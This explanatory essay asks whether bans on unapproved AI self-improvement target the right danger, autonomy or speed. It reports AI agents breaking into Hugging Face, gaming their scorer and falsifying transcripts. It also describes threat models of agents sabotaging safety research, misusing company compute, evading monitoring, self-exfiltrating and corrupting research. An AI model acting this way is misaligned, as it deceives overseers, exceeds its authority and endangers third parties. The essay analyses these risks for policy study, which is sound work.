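# Is AI self-improvement dangerous because it is autonomous or because it is fast?

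## What do bans on unapproved AI self-improvement say, and what is disputed?

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to make AI systems more capable. Some scientists think it could lead to catastrophe, and since 2024 groups of them have proposed international bans. The best-known proposals prohibit self-improvement only when no person has approved it, reflecting the view that the danger lies in AI that develops outside human direction. Critics reply that rapid improvement would be just as dangerous even if a manager approved it. The answer affects what a ban should prohibit, and whether a company planning to automate its own research would have to change its plans to comply.

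### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The wording comes from the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series for Chinese and Western scientists, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines, meaning limits on AI behaviour, use or development that nobody should cross. The first is that "No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". This covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The other four concern power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the deception of designers or regulators.

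The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), lists 25 signatories of the Beijing statement. They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Chinese governance experts Xue Lan and Fu Ying. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed. Nobody from an American AI company appears on the list. The statement is not binding. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the scientists' next meeting, in Venice, builds on it by calling for developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines like those in the Beijing statement.

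The words "should be able to" in the Beijing sentence restrict what a system is capable of. A system that could improve itself without approval therefore breaks the rule even if it never does so. The sentence also requires "assistance" in addition to approval. One could take this to mean that people must do some of the work, in which case fully automated improvement would break the rule even if people had approved it. The signatories did not specify how much help is enough or whose approval counts. They did call for governments to register large training runs, which suggests that they had more in mind than one engineer's approval, but they did not link registration to the approval requirement.

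FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own announcement, shortens the rule to a ban on systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve". This wording treats "unapproved" and "autonomous" as the same thing. They differ, because a company can approve research that its machines then carry out alone.

A second version of the rule came with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign run by two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. The campaign's announcement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), appeared on 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. On the campaign's website, titled *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* in French, the organisers give as one example a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves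 without explicit human authorization". They credit the idea to the Chinese and American scientists, but their wording drops "assistance", adds "significantly", and refers only to systems that improve "themselves", not to systems that build more capable successors.

The sentence on self-improvement is only an example, and the organisers do not endorse any specific red line. More than 300 prominent people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have signed the text, but it only urges governments to agree on some set of red lines by the end of 2026. The signatures therefore show support for red lines in general, but are poor evidence that anyone has considered the sentence on self-improvement.

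### Five terms

In this debate, self-improvement means that an AI system raises its own capabilities or builds a system of similar or greater ability. Usually, a company's current models help its staff build the next model by writing software, running tests or grading answers. The old model stays unchanged, although the term "self-improvement" tends to suggest a program that rewrites its own code. Without the Beijing signatories' extra sentence about new systems, a ban might therefore miss the usual case.

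Self-improvement becomes recursive when each improved system helps to make the next improvement. For example, a workshop might use its lathe to build a more accurate one, then use that one to build a third that is more accurate still. The definition applies whether the process speeds up, holds steady or gradually stops.

An approval qualifier is a phrase in a prohibition, such as "without explicit human approval", that permits the activity once a person has approved it. For example, under the rule "No extensions without planning permission", a householder with permission may build, and the rule itself doesn't limit how fast.

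Autonomy is the degree to which an AI system chooses, carries out and judges research steps without human direction. A taxi driver given only a destination has more autonomy than a learner driver whose instructor calls every turn. Speed is the rate at which AI capabilities rise per unit of calendar time, whoever directs the work. People who live by a river care how fast it rises, whether the cause is a storm or an engineer opening a dam. The cause matters to them mainly because they could ask an engineer to close the dam.

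A ban on unapproved self-improvement looks more like a licensing scheme than a red line as the term is usually understood. The Global Call's website defines red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", so human approval should not create an exception. *AI red lines* (World Economic Forum, 2025), by Russell and eight colleagues, similarly separates unacceptable uses, which are restrictions on people, from unacceptable behaviours, which an AI system must avoid even when a human asks for them. Its candidate behaviours include self-replication but not self-improvement, and it calls for any such line to be well defined, measurable and obviously right.

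Still, exceptions for permission are common, and some are sensible. The same list would bar AI systems from breaking into computers, meaning accessing them without authorisation. If the owner asks for the intrusion, it is a security test and no longer wrong, because the only wrong was the missing permission. Defenders of the approval qualifier treat self-improvement in the same way. Critics compare it to the weapons on the list, because a system that helps someone design a pathogen does just as much harm when its operator has agreed.

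### Four cases

Approval and speed vary independently, at least on paper, which gives four cases. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Case | What it might look like | Under an approval qualifier | In the critics' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and slow | A company's models write part of the code for the next model; staff review each stage and safety testing keeps up | Permitted | No objection on grounds of speed |
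| Approved and fast | Managers authorise thousands of automated researchers, which deliver a clearly better model every few weeks | Permitted | Should be prohibited |
| Unapproved and slow | An AI agent retrains a copy of itself on a rented server without its developer's knowledge, and gains little each time | Prohibited | Should be prohibited |
| Unapproved and fast | Such an agent obtains a great deal of computing power and builds one successor after another | Prohibited | Should be prohibited |

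Both sides would forbid the unapproved cases. They part over improvement that is approved and fast.

"Fast" needs a point of comparison, and the natural one is the pace at which people can respond. Safety measures, defences and laws follow a new capability with some delay, the adaptation lag. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a notation for this. They write *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t* and *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The gap between them is

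*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*),

and it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not prove control inadequate, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare.

The formula is shorthand, but it shows where the disagreement lies. Approval affects the control term, because a person who understands a proposal and can refuse it adds to control, while speed affects the capability term. A company could therefore widen the gap between capability and control even with every step approved, by improving its models faster than anyone could check them. An unapproved process could also widen the gap, even if progress were slow, because it removes people from the decision. Defenders of the qualifier can point out that a real power to refuse includes the power to slow the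 process down, but this only helps if the approver wants to use it.

### The forum exchange of September 2025

Both positions appeared in the comments under the Global Call's announcement on an online forum. One commenter suggested that the most important red line would be superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people roughly as people surpass animals, and that separate bans on things such as weapons and self-replication might do little to restrain such a system. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and was a lead organiser of the call, replied that one also wants a line against its precursors, "and this is why we have a red line on self-improvement". Elsewhere in the discussion he called self-improvement a true existential risk.

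The commenter then asked what the line would look like in practice. AI companies were already using AI to write research code, help design hardware, run evaluations and supply feedback in training. Even distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, could count as a kind of self-improvement. Perhaps the line would have to cover only fully autonomous self-improvement. But the commenter objected that a human who merely rubber-stamps AI systems' decisions might barely slow an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which better AI speeds up the research that yields better AI), especially at a very aggressive company.

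The commenter suggested two other designs. Regulators could measure how autonomous a company's research is and cap it at "only somewhat autonomous", though this might delay superintelligence without preventing it. Or they could ignore research methods and limit how capable an AI may be, for instance as measured by a benchmark of long real-world tasks such as running a small business.

The exchange was too short for either side to prove much. Segerie explained that the line is meant to block precursors to superintelligence. That aim is coherent, but the line achieves it only if superintelligence can't be reached without the forbidden activity, and a ban on only unapproved self-improvement leaves the approved kind as a way to get there. The commenter didn't estimate how much time human approval takes or saves. Their objection also assumes an approver who checks nothing, so it is weaker against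 one who reads the evidence and sometimes says no.

Segerie was not committed to the existing text either. He wrote that the exact wording "must emerge from a dedicated negotiation process" and that he had judged some draft wordings to be worse than nothing. He listed several stricter candidates, including an OpenAI threshold based partly on speed, meaning how quickly one model generation follows another. When another participant objected that there is no natural place to draw a line on self-replication, he answered that there is none in aviation or nuclear power either. Regulators in those fields pick a number, such as one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe per year, and enforce it. The same approach works fairly well for speed, provided that speed can be measured.

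### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one public attempt to do so. The research organisation Epoch AI computes it by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Globaia, which republishes the data, explains that raw percentages are hard to compare because different models have taken different tests. Epoch therefore uses the models that took several tests to estimate how difficult each test is, then uses those estimates to place all the models on one scale. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Earlier scores can change by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

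Epoch AI's latest figures, from September 2026, put progress at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without that feature have advanced by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The two recent rates are close despite their different start dates, so 14 to 15 points a year is a fair estimate of the current rate. If research went five times as fast, a year's progress at that rate would take about ten weeks.

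A regulator could use Epoch's index, the ECI, to notice an unusually fast year of AI progress, but the index is probably too imprecise to reveal an unusually fast month. Its 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or more than five months' progress at 14 points a year. The size of the recent acceleration also depends on the measure. Epoch found that progress nearly doubled in speed on the ECI but sped up by 40 per cent on the time horizons of the evaluation group METR, which track how long a task AI systems can complete.

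The index also doesn't distinguish gains made by human researchers from gains made by machines. Epoch notes that the acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. People at the companies chose both, so by this measure the pace of AI progress has already nearly doubled once under human direction. A ban on only unapproved self-improvement would not have covered that speedup.

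## Why might self-improvement without human direction be dangerous?

Researchers who choose a method, run it and read the results can notice a mistake and go back. If AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) do that work instead, they can introduce mistakes into the next model, or deliberately interfere with it, without anyone noticing. People who think the danger depends on a lack of human approval can therefore accept that AI progress nearly doubled in speed under human direction and still worry less about speed.

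The scientists who met in Beijing did not set out this reasoning. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks* (Zeng, Guan and colleagues) describes their five red lines as somewhat ad hoc, with no theory to explain or justify them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the missing argument for the line on self-improvement. It followed a two-day workshop of 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. The paper separates the risks of automating AI research, on which the case against autonomy rests, from the risks of rapid improvement, for which it sets a second threshold.

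### When agents do most of the research

Clymer and colleagues say that agents "automate most internal research and engineering" if a company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This work includes running experiments, building infrastructure and securing the company's computers.

A simple model shows how much help from agents this requires. If a company has 1,000 such staff, output is proportional to their number, and agents multiply each person's output by *a*, then giving up the agents would cut output from 1,000*a* to 1,000, a loss of 1,000(*a* − 1). Laying off half the staff but keeping the agents would lose 500*a*. The first loss is larger when *a* is greater than 2, so the company crosses the threshold once agents more than double each employee's output. In practice the company would keep its best people,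 so the half it laid off would probably contribute less than half the output, and a smaller gain from the agents would be enough.

The threshold therefore measures how much a company depends on its agents. A company could cross it even if every employee still worked there and a manager approved every project. Clymer and colleagues expect competition to push companies toward this dependence. They treat the threshold as a deadline for having safeguards ready, but stress that it is not binding.

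### Sabotage, and work that nobody ordered

Suppose some of the agents at such a company have misaligned goals, meaning goals their developers did not intend. The agents would have a reason to hide these goals, because developers who discovered them would retrain or withdraw the agents. Clymer and colleagues describe several ways the agents might hide them by interfering with safety work.

Companies already train models partly on text that other models have written, so agents that produce this text in bulk could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in the next model. Agents could also falsify the results of safety experiments, or delay the experiments by adding bugs to the code. If a company uses agents to monitor other AIs, those agents could fail to report what they see. Clymer and colleagues mention Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against a set of written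 principles. If the judging model overlooked harmful answers, it would teach the new model that they were acceptable.

Agents might also use the company's computers for work nobody ordered, which Clymer and colleagues call unauthorised internal deployment. An agent given computing power for experiments might use some of it to work on ways to evade the company's monitoring, or to copy itself to other machines. It might tamper with the servers so that staff no longer knew what code was running on them. Clymer and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists.

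These accounts, from April 2025, described what agents might do. A year later, METR provided some evidence on whether they could do it by assessing the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. According to a second-hand summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them robust against people actively trying to shut them down. This evidence suggests that the danger was real by early 2026, but that companies could still contain rogue deployments, at least if they noticed them.

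All of this could happen inside a project that a manager had approved. For example, a company might authorise its agents to generate training data, and the agents might then corrupt it. Permission to start the work would not prevent that. Clymer and colleagues therefore also ask developers to thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, including the parts that agents carry out, and not to let AI assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. They want developers to have tools to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, and a plan for restricting those agents or shutting them down.

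Clymer and colleagues add that a rogue employee could also cause such harm. A human would then be directing the agents, but without the company's authority, and the same monitoring would help. This suggests that the danger depends on whether someone responsible for the system knows what it is doing, and having a human somewhere in the process does not guarantee that.

### Faults passed from one generation to the next

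Unlike sabotage, a fault can pass from one generation of models to the next without any model working against its developers. For example, a model that grades answers during training might slightly favour those that sound confident. Its successor would learn to sound confident whether or not it is right, and would pass the fault on when it grades the answers used to train the next model.

Over many generations, even a small risk of this kind adds up. Suppose that each generation has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody detects, that the chances are independent, and that a fault persists once it is there. The probability of at least one such fault in *n* generations is

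1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each generation of a self-improving system has an independent 5 per cent chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one fault over ten generations is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. If a human check on each generation catches half of the faults, the chance that one gets through falls to 2.5 per cent per generation and 1 − 0.975<sup>10</sup>, or about 22 per cent, over ten. The 5 per cent figure is an illustrative assumption, but the pattern is similar for other small numbers.

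| Generations | No human check | Check catches half | Check catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 10% |

The formula doesn't include time, so ten generations carry a 40 per cent risk whether they take ten years or ten months. On these assumptions, slowing down helps only if the company builds fewer generations or uses the extra time to check them better. Better checks can reduce the risk a great deal, but building more generations can cancel the gain. If a company introduces a check that catches half the faults, then builds twenty generations instead of ten, the risk is back at 40 per cent.

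The figures may overstate the danger, because they leave out the chance that reviewers later find a fault they first missed. If reviewers had a one-in-two chance of finding each existing fault at every later generation, and removed those they found, the probability that any fault remained after the tenth generation would be only about 5 per cent. That is a strong argument for keeping people involved throughout, but it depends on each review being independent of the last. Reviewers who missed a fault because their tests don't cover it will probably miss it again.

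The calculation also shows that approval without a check does not reduce the risk. If a manager approved all ten generations in advance without examining any of them, the risk would remain at 40 per cent, the same as if the agents had asked nobody.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. This wasn't self-improvement, since the agents weren't trying to train a better model or build a successor. But it shows how agents inside a leading AI company behaved when they went beyond their authority, and how well the people in charge noticed.

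OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. It intended the agents to work without contacting one another. METR and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

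Many of these agents had received impossible tasks, and they were looking for a general way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They wrongly believed that it would check how they had obtained their answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks, yet they joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

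OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it warns that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This closely matches Clymer and colleagues' earlier prediction about agents using company computers for work nobody ordered.

The match with sabotage is looser. Agents looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own work, which an investigator would read, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. But the agents were apparently trying to pass the test, not to hide misaligned goals or influence a later model.

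The model mainly responsible may also have inherited a fault from its training. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind it, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment to cheat. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the finished model more inclined to do the same. This resembles a fault passing from one generation of models to the next, although here it would have passed from a training run into a model. The link is unproven, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to the particular training runs that reinforced it.

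OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. The technical report that OpenAI published with its summary dates the first messages between agents to May, and a team at OpenAI saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents that were taking the test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had seized control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and tightened its controls, but their leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' communications, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and made the connection the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that the company had missed several warning signs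 and failed to act on them.

Defenders of the approval qualifier can cite all this as evidence that agents will exceed their instructions when nobody is watching closely. But OpenAI had approved the tests, so a rule requiring only approval of the tests would have allowed them. For weeks, people were also in a position to stop the agents. They saw parts of the problem but did not understand how those parts fitted together, and formal approval would not have changed that. As automation increases, staff may understand even less of what their agents are doing.

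The evidence has limits. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and gave the company the right to redact non-public information. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. One reader of the forum version objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That offers some reassurance about the products, but much less about self-improvement, which would take place in the research environment where those guardrails were absent.

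### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

People who fear unapproved self-improvement assume that an AI left to itself would try to become more capable. The usual argument is that being more capable helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It's website about AI risk, makes this argument and concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways that people would like.

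Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) starts from the standard worry that a more capable AI might pursue goals that conflict with ours. An AI considering whether to build a more capable successor faces the same problem, because the successor might not share its goals and might destroy it. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, so his argument does not require AI to have feelings.

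An AI that copies its goal into a successor could still end up in conflict with it. Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips. If it receives credit only for clips it makes itself, a successor with the same rule will receive credit only for its own clips, and the two will compete for metal. The AI could avoid this by tying both systems to one shared score, but the successor might still learn the wrong goal from its training. In an experiment Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, in a setting where there were always more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, the first paper-clip AI might have learned to value bending metal, and its successor, having found a faster method, might learn to value casting it. The successor would make more clips, but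 the first AI would regard it as a failure.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on which of three abilities it gains first: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, or aligning a successor, which means ensuring that the successor shares its goals. If it can align successors first, it improves itself as much as it can as soon as it can. If it recognises the risk first, it waits until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks that recognising the risk will probably come first because it is the easiest of the three. Most people can follow the argument for the risk, whereas only a few can advance the state of the art in AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

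That last condition matters for a ban. If Salib is right, unapproved self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume, so a ban limited to it would prohibit something that would seldom happen anyway. His argument doesn't apply to approved self-improvement, because a company that has decided to build a better model doesn't need the current one to want a successor. Salib warns that people could push AI to superhuman levels directly. He adds in a podcast interview that the leading companies are deliberately building systems that will be good at improving AI (*Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement*, Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024). The rise in Epoch AI's index since he wrote doesn't refute his prediction, because people directed that progress.

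Salib's argument is weakest where an AI can align its successor, because such an AI has much less to fear from it. He accepts this, and says in the interview that an AI which solved alignment first would be "off to the races". He replies that if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too. That seems right, but it does not settle who would solve it first. Salib concedes that a system only slightly more capable than people might, and that there are "no guarantees".

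Salib's argument is also in tension with the one about inherited faults. An AI whose goals pass reliably from one generation to the next has little reason to hold back from improving itself, and any fault in those goals will pass on as well. If goals tend to drift, the AI has a reason for caution, but each new generation brings another chance of a fault. Salib's reasoning therefore reduces the danger only where goals drift and the AI is free to refuse.

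Some improvements may not put an AI's goals at risk. Salib grants that faster hardware would be fairly low-risk, although he thinks a large enough increase in speed might change a system's priorities. An AI might also add outside tools, or make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. These steps would probably achieve less than training a new model, but several together could still make a system considerably more capable, and perhaps better at judging which further changes are safe.

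The danger would remain even if only some AIs were reckless, because among many capable agents at many companies, those that gave no weight to the risk would improve themselves first. Salib also excludes systems that have no grasp of their own goals, since they couldn't recognise a threat to those goals. People might build narrow tools of this kind to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger.

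Zeng and colleagues offer a more general reason not to rely on an AI's caution. They see red lines as an external fail-safe that protects people when an AI's internal mechanisms fail. An AI's reluctance to build a successor would be one such mechanism. A defender of the ban could therefore hope that Salib is right about this reluctance and still want a rule for cases where he is wrong.

If Salib is right, people may need to watch their agents even more closely. He suggests that AIs which feared more capable successors might try to prevent humans from building them, by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or producing false results that lead researchers astray. He presents this as possible good news, because it might stop people from creating a superintelligence that would destroy them. But Clymer and colleagues list much the same acts as forms of sabotage, and the agents would be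 committing them against research that their company had approved.

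## Why might fast self-improvement be dangerous even with human approval?

People who regard speed as the hazard think a company could cause a catastrophe even if it had solved the problems of sabotage and inherited faults. Its agents might do only what people ask, and a manager might study the evidence on each new model before honestly approving work on the next. But governments, hospitals, banks and rival developers would also have to cope with each new model, and they would have less time to do so if the models came faster.

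### A threshold for rapid improvement

Clymer and colleagues set a threshold for this danger, separate from the one for automated research. AI agents cross it when they can improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using little computing power and no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. Capabilities are catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

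"Little computing power" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power behind notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, leading companies might expect to use 100 times as much in about three years.

A company could cross this threshold, like the one for automated research, even if a manager approved every model, because the definition concerns only what the company's agents could do.

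Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. Agents might improve their own algorithms, which would make them better at improving algorithms. Or they might keep the same learning method but produce better training data, learn from it, and then produce even better data. The paper presents both as speculative and says that nobody may ever cross the threshold. It proposes no way to measure the threshold, because a company can see that progress has stalled but can't easily tell whether a gradual slowdown will last. The workshop's participants expected that if improvement became this fast, safety measures and laws would fall further behind and dangerous systems would spread.

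### Defences that arrive late

Suppose that a new model makes some kind of attack possible, and that people need six months to develop and install a defence. If the best models improve by *r* points a year on Epoch AI's index and the defence takes *d* years, then by the time it is ready the frontier will have moved on by

*L* = *r* × *d*.

If AI capabilities rise 15 points a year, they rise 7.5 points during the six months defenders need to prepare a defence. At five times that pace, they rise 37.5 points in the same period, more than the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. To keep the lag at 7.5 points, the defenders would have to finish in about five weeks.

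Index points are a poor measure of danger, many new models will need no new defence, and defenders can start work before an attack becomes possible. But the formula shows why approval doesn't help here. The manager who approves each model affects neither *r* nor *d* unless they decide to wait.

Much of *d* depends on people and institutions outside the company, which may not speed up when AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years. AI might displace workers faster than they can retrain, and rushed lawmakers might pass restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

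Governments may also start responding late. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before public release and had no way to track the models that companies used internally. If a government learned of a dangerous capability three months after the company did, a six-month response would finish nine months after the capability appeared. At the faster pace, that is a lag of about 56 points. Clymer and colleagues therefore want companies to tell their governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, and suggest continuous testing of internal models and new legal powers to intervene.

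The power to monitor self-improvement more closely or pause it would be hard to use without agreement on when to use it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), there are no agreed signals for when to do either. Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Their threshold concerns improvement within about a year, so a company that began preparing when it crossed the threshold would finish most of these practices too late.

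Forethought uses a thought experiment to make the same point about political decisions. If the events of the century after 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. In the faster crisis, the president would have had the same authority to approve or refuse each step, but less time to think.

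If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. The trouble comes when people can't keep up with their technology. In Forethought's second version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have to make the same decisions with far less time to learn about them.

These difficulties would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. People would still have to decide how to contain new weapons, whether digital minds have rights, and who may claim resources in space. Forethought accepts that AI advisers might help a great deal. But some of these decisions would come before the advisers were good enough, and people would have to agree on the answers.

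### Attack before defence

The lag matters most when a dangerous capability arrives before the means of countering it. Chan and colleagues give an example in which either could come first. AI might help attackers build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it might also help governments forecast when and how attackers would use them. If forecasting were easier to automate, faster research would make people safer at any given level of threat.

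However, safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. An agent trying to make software faster can check the improvement by timing it, but an agent trying to make a model more honest might only teach it to hide its lies, and the test scores could look the same. If safety research is harder to speed up, a company that automated both kinds of research equally would make its models more capable faster than it made them safe.

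Some research also depends on physical experiments that take time. Forethought expects the largest gains in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. AI might therefore speed up the discovery of a biological threat more than the trials of a vaccine against it.

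In computer security, attackers and defenders often use the same capability. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help an intruder exploit them, so the outcome depends on who uses it first. A developer can give defenders a head start by giving them the model first. If the developer's nearest rival is 7.5 points behind, the head start lasts six months at today's pace, but only about five weeks if the whole industry moves five times as fast.

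Chan and colleagues mention that deterrence might offer some hope even if attack stays ahead of defense, since some scholars think it is how nuclear weapons have kept the peace. Other scholars dispute this. Deterrence works best between a few opponents who can identify one another, so it would probably work less well against criminals with a stolen model.

### A stolen system that keeps improving

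If a thief steals a model that can improve itself or build a better one, the thief can keep up with the developer instead of having an outdated model in a year. Clymer and colleagues note that the thief wouldn't need to assemble a skilled workforce, because the stolen system could do the research. An agent might also copy itself to outside computers without human help, acquire resources and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of self-improvement.

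The developer's approval process would have no effect on the stolen copy. A ban on unapproved self-improvement might not cover it either, because the Beijing wording doesn't specify whose approval counts. A criminal gang that told a stolen model to improve itself could claim that it had approved the improvement. A sensible court would reject that claim, but only by reading the text as requiring an authorised approver.

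For this reason, Clymer and colleagues ask for security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers and the AI systems themselves from taking the software. They expect this to require years of work and measures far beyond what leading companies had in 2025.

They are less sure that the spread of AI is bad overall. If more people had capable systems, more people could defend themselves, and power would be less concentrated. They still advise caution until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks. That seems right for systems that improve after the theft, because preparing for what a stolen system will become in a year is much harder than preparing for a fixed model that defenders can study.

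### A sudden lead

Another danger would remain even with good security, because a company that kept its system from everyone else could pull far ahead. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its rivals while all of them improve at 15 points a year. The gap is 3.75 points, which is less than the uncertainty in some models' scores. Now suppose the leader automates its research and improves five times as fast while the others continue as before. Three months later the gap is 18.75 points, and the rivals would need 15 months at their own pace to reach the leader's current level.

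The leader might be a company or a state. Forethought's researchers see a risk that whoever controls superintelligence could use it to take over, even if AI obeys its owners. Chan and colleagues also warn that if automation leaves a company with few human researchers, a handful of people could decide what to develop and deploy, with few checks from inside or outside the company.

Human approval offers no protection because the people giving it stand to gain. A chief executive who wants more power than any government has will approve each step. Employees might once have refused to do the work or reported it, but a company with automated researchers needs fewer employees. If self-improvement were slower, rivals, courts and legislatures would have more time to notice and respond.

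Fear of such a lead can also be a reason to go faster. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would support a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Governments that think a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage will be reluctant to slow down alone, even if they fear speed. Forethought suggests reducing the temptation to race before rapid improvement starts, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and agreeing to share power.

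### Who now argues from speed

Until recently this argument came mostly from researchers outside the companies. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

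The AI workers worry about the companies' own research. In this account, the companies have approved their projects and still control them, so a ban on unapproved self-improvement would not address the workers' concern. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they want the means to slow development if it ever becomes necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

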